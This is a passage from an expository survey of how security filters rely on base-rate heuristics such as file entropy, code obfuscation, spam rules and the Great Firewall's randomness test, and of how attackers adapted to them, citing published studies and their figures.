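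Tools have since adopted different thresholds. Li and colleagues report that the program analyser Manalyze uses 7.0 bits per byte. Detect It Easy, another analyser, lowered its threshold from 7.0 to 6.5 to detect more disguised files, while pefile and Malscan use 7.4 to reduce false positives. Li and colleagues tested a threshold of 7.0 on 9,828 unpacked programs from SourceForge, which hosts open-source software. It wrongly classed 17.26% as packed, more than four times the rate in the original proposal. The same threshold detected 76.35% of 3,776 programs packed with standard tools.

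These figures make it possible to estimate how much the two inferences behind the rule, from entropy to packing and from packing to malice, are worth together. Suppose the threshold works equally well on malicious and benign files, and take the packing rates from 2014. The rule would fire on

$$0.58 \times 0.7635 + 0.42 \times 0.1726 \approx 51.5\%$$

of malicious files and, by the same calculation with 0.54 and 0.46, on 49.2% of benign ones. The likelihood ratio would be 1.05. An operator who blocked high-entropy files would stop about half of everything.

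Many benign files cross the threshold because compression raises entropy, whatever the reason for compressing. An installer is largely a compressed archive with a small program that unpacks it. Common picture, sound and video formats are compressed too, and many programs contain such files. Qaiser and colleagues note that archives, self-extracting installers and media files fall in the same entropy range as packed malware. Li and colleagues' detector looks for packed data in other ways, but it still misclassified 29 of the 9,828 unpacked programs, mainly because they contained compressed or encrypted images and other resources.

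False positives also depend on the size of the region a tool measures. When a tool scores a whole program, ordinary code dilutes the effect of one compressed picture, but when it scores each section separately, the picture's section can cross the threshold alone. Li and colleagues found that scoring by section could increase false positives by up to 818%. The share of the file that looks random is a better clue to packing. They estimate that packed data makes up about 80% of a typical packed program, whereas comparably complex data usually makes up less than 10% of an unpacked one.

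Software that searches source code for leaked passwords and access keys also often relies on entropy. Many keys are strings of random characters, so the scanner flags strings with high entropy. But code also contains random identifiers and checksums (strings used to verify that a file has not changed). A key and a checksum that are both 40 hexadecimal digits long each look like 40 random draws from 16 symbols, so both have at most 4 bits of entropy per character and no entropy threshold can separate them. The scanner may also miss a password that someone chose because it was easy to remember. Both errors occur even though people usually leak keys by accident and are not trying to evade the scanner.

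### Rewritten code on ordinary websites

Most websites include JavaScript programs that run in the visitor's browser. Before publishing these scripts, developers often minify them, which shortens names and removes spaces so that pages load faster, or obfuscate them, which makes the code hard to understand. Attackers also obfuscate scripts to hide what they do. Rennhard, of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, and his co-authors stated the premise for treating obfuscation as a sign of an attack. They wrote that the only legitimate reason to obfuscate a script is to protect intellectual property, so few scripts are both benign and obfuscated.

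In *Anything to Hide?* (2019), Skolka, Staicu and Pradel examined 424,023 different scripts from the 100,000 most popular websites. They trained one classifier to recognise minified or obfuscated code and another to recognise obfuscation alone. The first flagged 38.5% of the scripts and the second 0.67%, or 2,842 scripts. The premise that such code is rare in ordinary scripts therefore holds for obfuscated code but not for minified and obfuscated code taken together. A filter that cannot distinguish the two, perhaps because it looks for meaningless names and very long lines, would flag more than a third of ordinary scripts.

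Two years later, Moog, Demmel and colleagues, in *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*, reported that 68.60% of scripts on the 10,000 most popular sites were rewritten, but only 0.40% were obfuscated. They attribute the difference from the earlier 38.5% partly to site popularity, since almost 80% of scripts on the top 1,000 sites were rewritten, compared with about 65% on sites ranked between 90,000 and 100,000. They also attribute it to Skolka and colleagues' exclusion of files larger than 40 kilobytes. Moog and colleagues found that 73% of the minified versions of 120 popular code libraries exceeded that limit.

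Both surveys relied on classifiers, and because obfuscation is so rare, false positives could account for most of what they counted. Moog and colleagues checked for this by reading 100 scripts labeled obfuscated by their classifier, and they confirmed 99 of the labels. They also read 100 scripts labeled regular and confirmed only 83. If that sample is representative, the true share of rewritten scripts was closer to 74% than to 68.60%.

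How useful the rule looks depends on which benign code the malicious scripts are compared with. Moog and colleagues had three malicious collections, in which 29%, 66% and 73% of scripts were rewritten. Compared with scripts on popular websites, these rates give likelihood ratios between 0.4 and 1.1, so for one collection an alarm would be evidence that a script was benign. But in popular packages from npm, a repository of JavaScript components, only 8.7% of scripts were rewritten, which raises the likelihood ratios to between 3.3 and 8.4. Many of these packages run on servers, where the code does not have to travel over a network each time, so developers have less reason to shrink it.

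The false-positive rate also depends on whether the filter judges single scripts or whole sites and packages. On the top 10,000 sites, 68.60% of scripts were rewritten, and 89.4% of sites had at least one such script. For npm, the figures are 8.7% of scripts and 15.14% of packages. The higher figures apply when an operator blocks a whole site or package because of one script.

Neither survey established that its ordinary scripts were harmless. Moog and colleagues assumed theirs were because the sites were popular. When Skolka and colleagues ran their obfuscated scripts, 341 of 2,924 accessed browser cookies, and one read a precise clock 336,000 times, which they considered likely to be part of a timing attack. Some of the obfuscation in ordinary web code may therefore conceal tracking or attacks, and whether an alarm on such a script is false depends on what the operator wants to stop.

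### Scanners for software packages

Python programmers download shared packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish. In 2020 PyPI began a trial of automated malware checks. Four rules checked for suspicious operations in the file that runs when someone installs a package. By 2022 the administrators had turned the checks off.

*Hunting malware on package repositories*, by Vu, Newman and Meyers, describes a benchmark of PyPI's malware checks and two other scanners on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. The full study appeared in 2023 as *Bad Snakes*. Dark Reading reported that PyPI's checks caught 59% of the malicious packages but also flagged a third of the popular ones and 15% of the random ones. The checks were thus about four times as likely to flag a malicious package as a random one, but less than twice as likely to flag a malicious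 package as a popular one.

The other two scanners did worse when they searched every Python file in a package. According to an earlier version of the study, *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), they flagged a larger share of the popular packages than of the malicious ones. False-positive rates across the benchmark reached 97%, and one benign package set off 145,799 alerts. Popular packages contain more code, so the rules have more chances to fire.

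With a threshold above four alerts per package, the scanners flagged fewer malicious packages, and in one configuration none, but still produced false positives. Some rules were better than others at telling the groups apart. Network operations in the installation file were most common in malicious packages, while code that starts other programs appeared about equally often in every group. The most frequent alert in benign packages was for metaprogramming, or code that generates or modifies other code. This is a normal technique in Python, though it may look to a rule writer like an attempt to hide something.

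In interviews for the study, two people who had built or run the checks and an academic researcher said that even a false-positive rate of 0.01% was too high for a repository. At 5%, administrators would have to inspect thousands of packages a week. At 0.01%, they would have perhaps a handful to inspect, but reviewing malicious packages already took all the time they were willing to spend. The interviewees were much less concerned about misses, because they wanted to remove frequent, low-effort attacks and believed that a sophisticated attacker could always get past automated checks.

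Security companies and independent researchers outside the repository still run their own scanners, sort through the false alarms and send PyPI the cases they have confirmed. Discoveries bring them publicity, so they have reason to accept a false-positive rate that volunteers could not handle.

The results were similar for Linux distributions, which package an operating system with thousands of programs. In *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) tested six open-source scanners on benign and malicious packages. They had made many of the malicious ones by inserting known malicious code into ordinary software. Most of the scanners produced many false positives and seldom found the malware, and those with few false positives usually missed too much. The researchers also interviewed maintainers of five distributions, of which only Wolfi actively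 scanned for malware. Three of the researchers worked for the company that maintains Wolfi.

### Sample size, groups and drift

A benchmark of a few thousand packages could not have shown that a scanner met the administrators' standard, even if it had raised no false alarms at all. If a rule fires on a fraction *f* of benign items, the chance that it passes *n* randomly chosen ones is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *f*, a surveyor who sees no false alarms needs

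$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

items. For a rate of 0.01%, that is about 30,000. The Python benchmark had 2,416 benign packages, so a perfect result would only have shown that the rate was below about 0.12%. Testing a detector against Axelsson's limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 benign events.

False alarms can also fall unevenly across senders, which an average doesn't show. A false-positive rate of 0.1% could mean that everyone loses one message in a thousand, or that one sender in a thousand loses every message. SpamAssassin's rule against encoded text came closer to the second case, since it fired on ordinary mail from people who had a particular edition of Windows. The few people affected barely change the average, and a survey that samples mainly other users may miss them.

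Skolka and colleagues found that the share of rewritten scripts ranged from 28% to 73% across categories of website, with advertising and search engines at the top. Obfuscation was especially common on sites with adult content. They found rewriting in 55.38% of scripts loaded from another company's site, compared with 30.18% of a site's own scripts.

Because of such differences, a measured rate goes out of date even if nobody changes their habits. The overall rate of 38.5% implies that about a third of the scripts came from other companies. If that share rose to half, the overall rate would rise to 42.8%, even though each group rewrote its code as often as before. Habits also change over time. Moog and colleagues examined monthly snapshots of the top 2,000 websites from 2015 to 2020 and found that the share of rewritten code increased, which they attribute to developers' growing concern with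 loading times. A rule written for the web of 2015 would have produced more false alarms each year even if attackers did nothing.

Changes to the filter can have the same effect. When Detect It Easy lowered its entropy threshold to 6.5, it began treating programs that scored between 6.5 and 7.0 as suspicious. An operator who had measured false positives under the old version would have had to measure them again.

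A feature that suggests malware in one population can suggest benign software in another. Windows and macOS let publishers digitally sign their programs, and a filter might treat a missing signature as a warning. On macOS, Attigah and Igbe found that 93.0% of malicious programs were unsigned. But in the 2014 Windows downloads, 66% of malicious files were signed and only 30.7% of benign ones were, so a filter that flagged unsigned files would have caught a smaller share of the malware than of the legitimate software. Like the benign averages, the malicious average combined very different rates. Among droppers, which install other malware and often have to persuade a user to run them, 85.6% were signed, compared with 1.2% of programs that steal banking details.

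### Inferring attackers' behaviour from a survey

A survey of benign content can refute the claim that a feature is rare, but it doesn't show how attackers would respond to a rule. The malicious samples in a survey are weak evidence of that, because they include only attacks that somebody caught and labelled, and the mix depends on who collected them. Moog and colleagues' three malicious collections came from different suppliers and contained different kinds of attack, which is probably why their rates of rewritten code ranged from 29% to 73%.

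Moog and colleagues read 100 of the malicious scripts that the classifier called regular and judged only 25 to be regular. Another 57 had scrambled names but an otherwise normal structure, and the researchers could not decide about the other 18. They suggest that some attackers add a large amount of ordinary code to a small obfuscated payload to evade detection. That would be adaptation, but a few scrambled names could equally be the default output of the attacker's tool.

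The same doubt applies to the low rate of packing in Mac malware. Attackers may have stopped packing because scanners noticed it, or they may never have needed to pack, and a single count would be 1.36% in either case. Distinguishing these explanations requires dated observations of attacks from before and after a filter began to look for the feature.

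## Records of deployed filters: how fast attackers changed

In 2005, SpamAssassin's developers were discussing how long a rule could stay effective once spammers could read it. One of them, Justin Mason, replied with the history of a single rule in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, a post on his site jmason.ie.

The rule looked for a certain format of MIME boundary, the marker line that separates the parts of an email, such as a text and a picture. The program that sends the email generates the boundary, so the format is a clue to which program the sender used. The format the rule looked for appeared in 17.46% of the spam in SpamAssassin's collection and in none of the legitimate mail.

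A contributor proposed the rule on 15 May 2004. It entered the project's public code a day later and reached ordinary users in mid-September, with version 3.0.0. Mason expected the rule's hits to drop from late May if spammers watched the code, and from September if they reacted only to new versions. He counted hits in every two-hour window from January 2004 to May 2005. Hits stayed about even during the four months before the release. They declined a little more after it, but so slowly that a year after the proposal the rule was still hitting "a good portion of spam".

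Mason offered two speculative explanations. Many spammers probably used pirated copies of bulk-mailing programs and could not get updates, so switching would have meant finding another program. They may also have had little reason to care about SpamAssassin because the customers of AOL, then a very large internet provider, were a much bigger target.

The second explanation matters for the switching condition because a spammer's losses depend on the share of all recipients that the filter protects. If a filter catches 80% of messages with a feature but protects only 5% of recipients, the spammer loses 4% of their income. Dropping the feature is profitable only if it costs less than that.

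Mason chose this rule to show that some very successful rules last a long time, so it probably outlived most others.

### Six filters and twelve years of spam

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues compared hundreds of rules in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010). They ran 2,223,353 messages through six SpamAssassin releases dated from October 2002 to June 2009. The messages came from an archive that had collected spam since 1998 through spam traps, which are addresses that nobody uses for real correspondence. They switched off rules that consulted outside blacklists, because some of the old blacklists were unavailable, and kept those that examined the message itself.

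The rules in an old filter release don't change, so they can be used to measure how spam changed. Running the 2002 rules on spam from 2009 shows how much of it still had the features that developers knew about in 2002. The reverse test, with the 2009 rules and spam from 2002, shows whether spammers were already using features that developers had not yet noticed.

For each release, Calais Guerra and colleagues tracked how many of its new rules matched an average message over time. This average fell after the release date for five of the six releases. It did not fall for the 2009 release, probably because spammers had not yet had time to react. The average fell most slowly for the 2002 release, but the researchers had no earlier release to compare it with, so they counted all 655 of its rules as new, including any that had already been in use for some time.

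They take the decline as a sign that spammers notice when a filter detects a tactic and then use it less. But some decline would have occurred even if every spammer had ignored SpamAssassin. Developers write rules for features that are common in current spam, so they tend to add a rule when its feature is near its peak. If features come and go for other reasons, such as the end of an advertising campaign, most of those at a peak one year will be less common the next. Separating the two effects would require a control group of equally common features that no filter looked for. The study had none, and assembling one would be hard because commercial filters with secret rules were screening the same spam.

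A second comparison matched each message to the release whose full set of rules fit it best. Every release except the one from 2002 did best on spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

That drop coincides with a change in the archive, so it may not show a very fast reaction. Wang, Irani and Pu used the same archive for *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013). They report that one of the traps had a wildcard address, which accepts mail for any name at a domain, and that it received more and more spam, mostly duplicates. The archive's owner disabled that address after 2006. A few prolific senders could therefore have dominated the 2006 sample and vanished from the next one without changing anything.

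SpamAssassin's developers replaced their rules quickly as well. By July 2003, they had removed 347 of the 655 rules in the October 2002 release. The 2009 release dropped 253 of its predecessor's 636 rules and added only 92. Calais Guerra and colleagues see these removals as evidence that the rules no longer captured what spammers did. The developers may have removed some rules for other reasons, such as matching legitimate mail.

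Much of the spam still stayed the same for years. The researchers sorted the messages into four groups by which releases would have marked them as spam at the default threshold.

| Group | Share of the archive | Which releases caught it |
|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam | 41% | All six, at rates from 57% to 98% |
| Spam that newer rules caught | 36% | At most 7% up to 2004, 22% in 2005, at least 99% from 2007 |
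| Spam that only the newest rules caught | 12% | Nearly all in 2009, at most 20% before |
| Resistant spam | 11% | At most a third, in any release |

The 36% group still made up almost half of the spam in the archive in 2010, three years after a free, public filter had begun to catch nearly all spam of that kind. Classical spam made up about another 20%. The resistant spam came mostly from before 2002. The researchers think an even older filter had probably caught it and nearly eliminated it, after which developers stopped keeping rules for it.

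Calais Guerra and colleagues conclude that filters face many adversaries at different stages of development. Some adopt new techniques early, while others keep old ones because they rely on old software or still believe the techniques work. In 2010 the share of spam that best matched the 2007 rules rose again, and they suggest that spammers may have returned to tactics that the 2009 release detected less well. In Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game, words went in and out of use in the same way.

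### Extinction and coexistence

Calton Pu and Steve Webb examined the same question in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), using a single SpamAssassin release. They borrowed the terms "extinction" and "coexistence" from biology. A feature goes extinct if its share of spam falls to zero or nearly zero during the study period. It coexists with filters if spammers keep using it at a steady rate, particularly through the end of the period.

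Calais Guerra and colleagues looked for both patterns by comparing how common each feature was before and after the release that first detected it. Most features became less common, but some became several times more common. The table gives examples from their two lists. The greeting in the last rows is the name a sending computer uses to identify itself when it delivers mail.

| Feature | Release with the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
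|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook-style message identifier | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| "Remove" in the subject line | 2002 | 11% | 0% |
| Web-formatted text with no plain version | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Outlook Express named as the sending program | 2002 | 1% | 5% |
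| Greeting that suggests a temporary address | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Greeting that contains four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

The rule for invalid dates catches less than 3% of spam in SpamAssassin's own count, but it would once have caught almost a quarter. Spammers can easily avoid it by using a mailing program that writes dates correctly. Most features on the extinct list are just as easy to drop, because they are formatting errors or stock phrases. However, the list defines "extinct" loosely, since it includes web-only formatting, which still appeared in 18% of spam after the rule came out.

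Five of the ten features listed as growing concern the greeting and depend on the computer that sends the message. Spammers in those years were moving to networks of hijacked computers, many of them in homes, so these features probably grew because spammers changed how they sent mail. That change was probably worth more to them than avoiding a few rules. Spammers also have less reason to avoid any single SpamAssassin rule, because one match may not be enough to push a message over the threshold.

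Coexistence helps the defender as long as legitimate mail still lacks the feature. After its release, the rule for greetings with four numbers caught more than four times the share of spam it would have caught before.

The timing of a decline can also suggest that a filter didn't cause it. Pu and Webb found that spammers' use of web formatting to disguise text rose in 2003 and declined slowly from the end of that year. They attributed the decline to filters. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin first included rules against these tricks in version 3.0.0, released in 2004, and consider this consistent with Pu and Webb's explanation. But the decline began months before that release. Other filters may have started catching the tricks earlier, or spammers may have dropped them for other reasons.

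In *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study using 169,274 spam messages received in South Africa between 2003 and 2007. The messages came from a personal mail server and a service with about 3,000 users in schools.

| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 48% | 51% |
| Coexisting | 13% | 31% |
| Variable or mixed | 39% | 18% |

The extinction figures are close partly because of how Irwin and Friedman defined extinction. Pu and Webb had not published their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own formulas. Under these, a feature counts as extinct if it was consistently absent, even if spammers had never used it much. A feature missing from the last month of the study also can't count as coexisting. The collection averaged 3,385 messages a month, so a feature present in one spam message out of 5,000 had about an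 even chance of being missing from the last month by luck. Irwin and Friedman warn that differences in filter version, spam sources and formulas severely limit the comparison.

A spam technique that dies out can also come back. Wang and colleagues found that the share of spam containing web pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, with low points in 2006 and 2008, so a study that ended in 2006 would have recorded a decline.

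Terry Sullivan argued at a 2004 conference that the volatility of spam was a myth. His data came from Thomas Juntunen, who had saved all the spam he received since late 2000 and ran about 12,000 messages through a recent version of SpamAssassin. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan analysed 2,500 messages with principal component analysis, a technique that condenses many measurements into a few combined ones. One combined measure, which did not change over time, held 70% of the information in the test results, and another, which did change, held 16%. Juntunen (2004) summarised the result in a mailing-list post as "spam changes a lot more slowly than common thought suggests".

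Sullivan's method made that result more likely. A single version of SpamAssassin detects only features its developers had already written rules for, so a new trick that matched no rule would not have counted as a change. The messages also came from one person's mail.

Sharma, Myers and Lewis, of the email-security company Proofpoint, described much faster change in *Continual feature selection*. They wrote that a feature might be very important at one time and irrelevant a few months later, as spam campaigns changed. They were discussing filters with hundreds of thousands of features, whereas SpamAssassin had a few hundred rules. Both accounts could be right, because a product's name disappears from spam when its campaign ends, while traces of a mailing program remain as long as spammers use it.

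### Phishing and spam in 2025 and 2026

More recent records also show some features changing greatly and others hardly at all. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.9 million phishing emails that members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, reported between June 2025 and June 2026. A language model sorted the emails by theme, impersonated organisation and the action the sender requested. Its labels for the requested action scored 0.99 out of 1 against those of two human researchers.

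The largest change was in fake invoices. The share that asked the recipient to make contact offline, mainly by telephone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. A filter that looks for suspicious links finds none in a message that gives only a phone number. Many of these emails also contain little text to inspect, because the message is in an attached PDF. Emails with PDFs had much shorter texts than the others in the collection. Of all the PDFs, 64.6% combined an invoice, an offline contact and the name of a private company.

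Attackers may have made this change to evade filters, but a phone call also lets them persuade the victim directly. The 2015 figure comes from an older collection, so some of the difference may be due to who gathered the emails. Most phishing emails still use links, although filters have inspected links for many years. In the 2025–2026 collection, 73.0% of emails asked the recipient to follow a link, and fewer than 5% contained a PDF. Over the decade, emails about account problems shifted from mentioning mailboxes to mentioning cloud storage, but they still made much the same requests.

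Spammers now also use language models, which can remove the spelling and grammar mistakes that a filter might count as signs of spam. A study by researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda found that 51% of spam in April 2025 was AI-generated, Columbia Engineering reported. In the same report, the study's lead author, Wei Hao, said that attackers mainly used AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategies. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, however, Hao said that evading spam filters was one of the two main purposes for which attackers used AI.

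Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes reworded versions of the same message, which attackers appear to compare to see which get past defences and attract more clicks. Testing versions against defences would be adaptation, but the same versions would also help a spammer who cared only about clicks. Rewriting a message with a language model costs very little, so spammers have reason to do it even if grammar doesn't affect filtering.

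### Malware that keeps its entropy low

In 2010, researchers discussed in theory how packed malware could avoid high entropy. Two years later, others found samples of Zeus, a well-known malware family, that used simple measures to do so. Most analysts still treated such cases as rare exceptions.

Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues tested that assumption in *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (2020). They collected 50,000 malicious Windows programs submitted between 2013 and 2019 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. More than 20 engines had flagged each program. The entropy rule would classify all of them as unpacked, because no file, and no section of any file, reached the usual threshold of 7 bits per byte.

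To find out which programs were packed, the researchers ran each one on an isolated machine for up to 40 minutes and recorded every memory address it wrote to. They counted a program as packed if it ran at least 800 bytes of code it had just written, and discarded 3,705 samples that did too little to count as a proper run.

Of the remaining 46,295 programs, 14,583 (31.5%) were packed in a way that kept their entropy low. Another 11.6% contained high-entropy data in places that the common checks did not measure. In a separate set of 476 samples from espionage and other targeted campaigns, 15% used low-entropy packing.

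These figures show that many packed programs pass the entropy test, but not how many malware authors changed their methods because of it. They give the share of low-entropy malware that is packed. Measuring the change in methods would require the share of packed malware that has low entropy, and its trend over time. The sample can provide neither, because it excluded high-entropy files and combined seven years of data. The figures are also based on files rather than authors, and three malware families account for about half of the packed samples.

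The programmers' motives are also unclear. About three-quarters of the low-entropy packed programs used simple scrambling, which a programmer might choose because it is easy. Roughly 12% used methods that actively lower entropy, which is better evidence of intent, although some of these methods also have ordinary uses.

Other detection tools did not make up for the weakness of the entropy rule. Detect It Easy found no known packer in the samples, which the researchers had expected because most of the malware used custom packing. Two other tools reported known packers more often in unpacked programs than in packed ones. PEiD's signatures matched 2.6% of the packed programs and 13.1% of the unpacked ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.2. Manalyze's matched 1.7% and 9.6%. Some malware writers may have planted traces of a known packer to mislead analysts, but the researchers also found that many of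 PEiD's signatures were too general.

Mantovani and colleagues trained classifiers on all the features from 15 earlier approaches to detecting packing. The classifier that found the most packed programs missed 12% to 16% of them and wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of the unpacked ones. Another wrongly flagged only 0.2% of unpacked programs but missed about 30% of packed ones. Earlier studies, whose packed samples mostly had high entropy, had reported far lower error rates.

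Malicious documents sent by email change much faster, at least in their exact contents. Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020) reports that 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocks differ from day to day. A filter that recognised only documents it had seen the day before would therefore miss most of them. A new document can still have the same suspicious features as an old one, and Gmail's filters recognised these documents despite the differences. The figure therefore measures how quickly a list of known files goes out of date, and it covers only documents that Gmail blocked.

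In late 2019 Google added a scanner that extracts scripts from Office documents, deobfuscates them and passes the resulting features to a trained model. Google reports that the scanner increased the number of script-carrying malicious documents it detected each day by 10%, and raised the detection rate for sudden bursts of attacks by 150%. The larger gain against bursts suggests that the older filters were weakest against attacks that ended before anyone could update a rule. Google did not publish the underlying detection rates or the number of false positives.

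### Ransomware that encrypts only part of a file

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. Some protective software applies the entropy heuristic here too, by watching for files that suddenly start to look random. Harmless programs seldom change many readable documents this way in quick succession.

In *LockFile ransomware's box of tricks*, Mark Loman of the security company Sophos described a ransomware family that appeared in July 2021 and left parts of each file unencrypted. He measured the effect with a chi-squared test, which compares how often each byte value occurs with how often it would occur in random data. Random data scores low. An ordinary text document scored about 3.85 million. The same document scored 334 after encryption by DarkSide, an older family, and about 1.79 million after encryption by LockFile. A detector that relied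 on this test could easily mistake the LockFile version for an ordinary document.

Little more than a year after LockFile appeared, other attackers were widely adopting its method, according to SentinelOne's *Crimeware Trends*, which the Cloud Security Alliance republished in October 2022. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (Ineza, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes its use as still increasing. The less of a file the ransomware encrypts, the less the file's byte frequencies change. For each common file type, Ineza and colleagues derive an upper limit on how well any detector based on those frequencies can perform.

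This was a quick change for such a large group of attackers, and evading detection was only one reason for it. Partial encryption is also faster, so the attacker can do irreversible damage before anyone intervenes. According to Loman, DarkSide and two other families already encrypted only the first part of large files for that reason. An attacker who gains speed by giving up a feature benefits from the change overall and would make it even if no filter looked for that feature.

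LockFile avoided one heuristic, but Sophos says its product stopped the ransomware on the first day with a different method. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it fits the theory that attackers gain less from dropping a feature when other defences catch the new version.

### A national firewall against random-looking traffic

The largest recorded deployment of a randomness rule was on China's national firewall. Some tools for getting around the country's censorship encrypt every byte they send, leaving no recognisable text or header. Their connections, which look random from the first byte, are unusual because ordinary encrypted connections begin with a readable exchange about which encryption to use. Here the "attackers" were people trying to reach blocked sites, and a false positive was a blocked connection that didn't use such tools.

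From 2019, the firewall used the randomness of traffic only to choose which servers to test. It sent test messages to those servers and blocked any whose replies showed that they ran a circumvention tool. The tools' developers changed the replies to prevent this, and from September 2020 the tools worked again. In November 2021 the firewall began to block connections for looking random, without testing the server first. Wu, Sippe and colleagues, who measured the new system for *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023), believe that the developers' success against the test messages partly explains the change.

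The researchers worked out the firewall's rules by sending it crafted traffic and observing what it blocked. To estimate the false-positive rate, they applied the same rules to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder in the summer of 2022, without blocking anything. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of them, or 9.7 million. Few of these probably came from anti-censorship tools, because many began with the same six bytes, which random data would almost never do. The most common opening accounted for 5% of the 9.7 million.

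The estimate depends on how accurately the researchers had reconstructed the firewall's rules. To check this, they took 442,928 different openings from connections the reconstructed rules would have blocked and sent them through the real firewall, which let only one pass. But the benign traffic came from one American university, and traffic leaving China may contain a different mixture.

A false-positive rate of 0.6% would be far too high for a filter covering a whole country. If one connection in 1,000 came from an anti-censorship tool and the rule caught them all, there would be about six false alarms for every true one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the operator limited the damage in two ways.

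The firewall applied the rule only to certain ranges of addresses. The researchers tested 5.5 million addresses outside China and found that 98% were unaffected. The affected ones belonged to popular data centres that rent out servers, where people often run anti-censorship tools. Narrowing the scope raises the prevalence of these tools among the connections the rule checks. If one connection in 20 to those addresses came from such a tool, the same rule would have a precision of about 90%.

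Even for these addresses, the firewall blocked a random sample of about 26% of the connections that met its criteria. Random blocking reduces false alarms and detections in the same proportion, so it does not improve precision for single connections. But after each block, the firewall also blocked further connections from the same user to the same port on that server for three minutes. Someone who made five matching connections had a 78% chance of triggering at least one block, compared with 26% for someone who made one. The scheme therefore most affected people who used the same server repeatedly, as users of anti-censorship tools do. It also reduced the number of connections that the firewall had to inspect.

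In January 2022, about two months after the blocking started, the tools' developers began releasing versions that evaded the rule. The researchers had helped them by explaining how the rule worked. A few developers could also protect millions of users with one update, whereas Mason's spammers with pirated software had no one to supply updates. When the researchers repeated their tests in February 2023, the firewall was still using the same rules and the updated tools reportedly still worked.

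According to slides by Wu, the blocking ended on 15 March 2023, 16 months after it began and two days after the end of a national political session. The operator may have decided that the rule no longer caught enough to justify its false positives. But the blocking had also begun within days of another major political meeting, so the operator may have timed both decisions to the political calendar.

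## Experiments on spam and malware filters

Researchers can seldom tell from a deployed filter's records why attackers changed their content, because many of the changes also had other benefits, such as speed. They can isolate a filter's response in an experiment by altering a message or program without changing what it does, then comparing how the filter treats the two versions. This measures how much the filter depends on a feature and how much work it takes to remove that feature, but not whether real attackers would do the work.

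### Adding words to spam

Many spam filters of the early 2000s learned from labelled mail how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate messages. Words much more common in one than the other had a large effect on a message's score, so such a filter amounted to thousands of small base-rate heuristics. Spammers responded by adding words common in legitimate mail to outweigh the suspicious ones.

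Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested whether added words could get spam past two open-source filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes. They started from one short spam message that both filters caught and added between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 versions at each length. CRM114 caught every version, and adding common English words raised its median spam score. SpamBayes, which can also class a message as "unsure", passed 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate when 100 common words were added. Random dictionary words were less effective, with 858 versions passing when 400 were added.

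Tony Meyer, a SpamBayes developer, repeated the experiment that September and described it in a mailing-list post, *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* (2004). The filter failed in much the same way when he trained it on public collections of mail, as Wittel and Wu had, but it passed none of the altered messages when he trained it on his own mail. The table shows how many of the 1,000 versions with added common words SpamBayes passed as legitimate.

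| Training | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittel and Wu, public mail | 0 | 943 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wittel and Wu, public mail and the original spam message | 0 | 735 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Meyer, public mail | 319 | 781 | 986 | 975 |
| Meyer, his own mail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The added words still had some effect on Meyer's personal filter. Under one of his three training methods, it classed 827 of the versions with 400 extra words as unsure, so he would have had to look at them himself.

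Paul Graham, who popularised this kind of filter, predicted in 2002 that training it on each recipient's own mail would help. The words that best indicate legitimate mail, such as friends' names and job jargon, differ between recipients, and a spammer cannot know them. Graham-Cumming (2006) quotes this argument in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, a review of the early experiments. He also reports a criticism of Wittel and Wu's test, which used messages with very little header information. Most filters of this type rely heavily on headers, so the test removed much of the evidence they normally use.

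### Effort, access and retraining

The number of words a spammer must add depends on how much the spammer can find out about the filter. Lowd and Meek measured this in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), using 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled. They trained a naive Bayes filter, like the one in Dalvi and colleagues' word-adding game, and a maximum-entropy filter, which sets the weights of all the words together (the name is unrelated to file entropy).

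The table shows how many words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many test messages the attacker had to send to find those words.

| Attacker's knowledge | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word counts only | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
| Tests to find any helpful words | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Tests to find the most helpful words | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

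For each filter, the figures for public word counts come from the best of four word collections. The best collection for naive Bayes was the worst for maximum entropy, so a spammer who could not test the collections would not know which to use. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them that they had become signs of spam.

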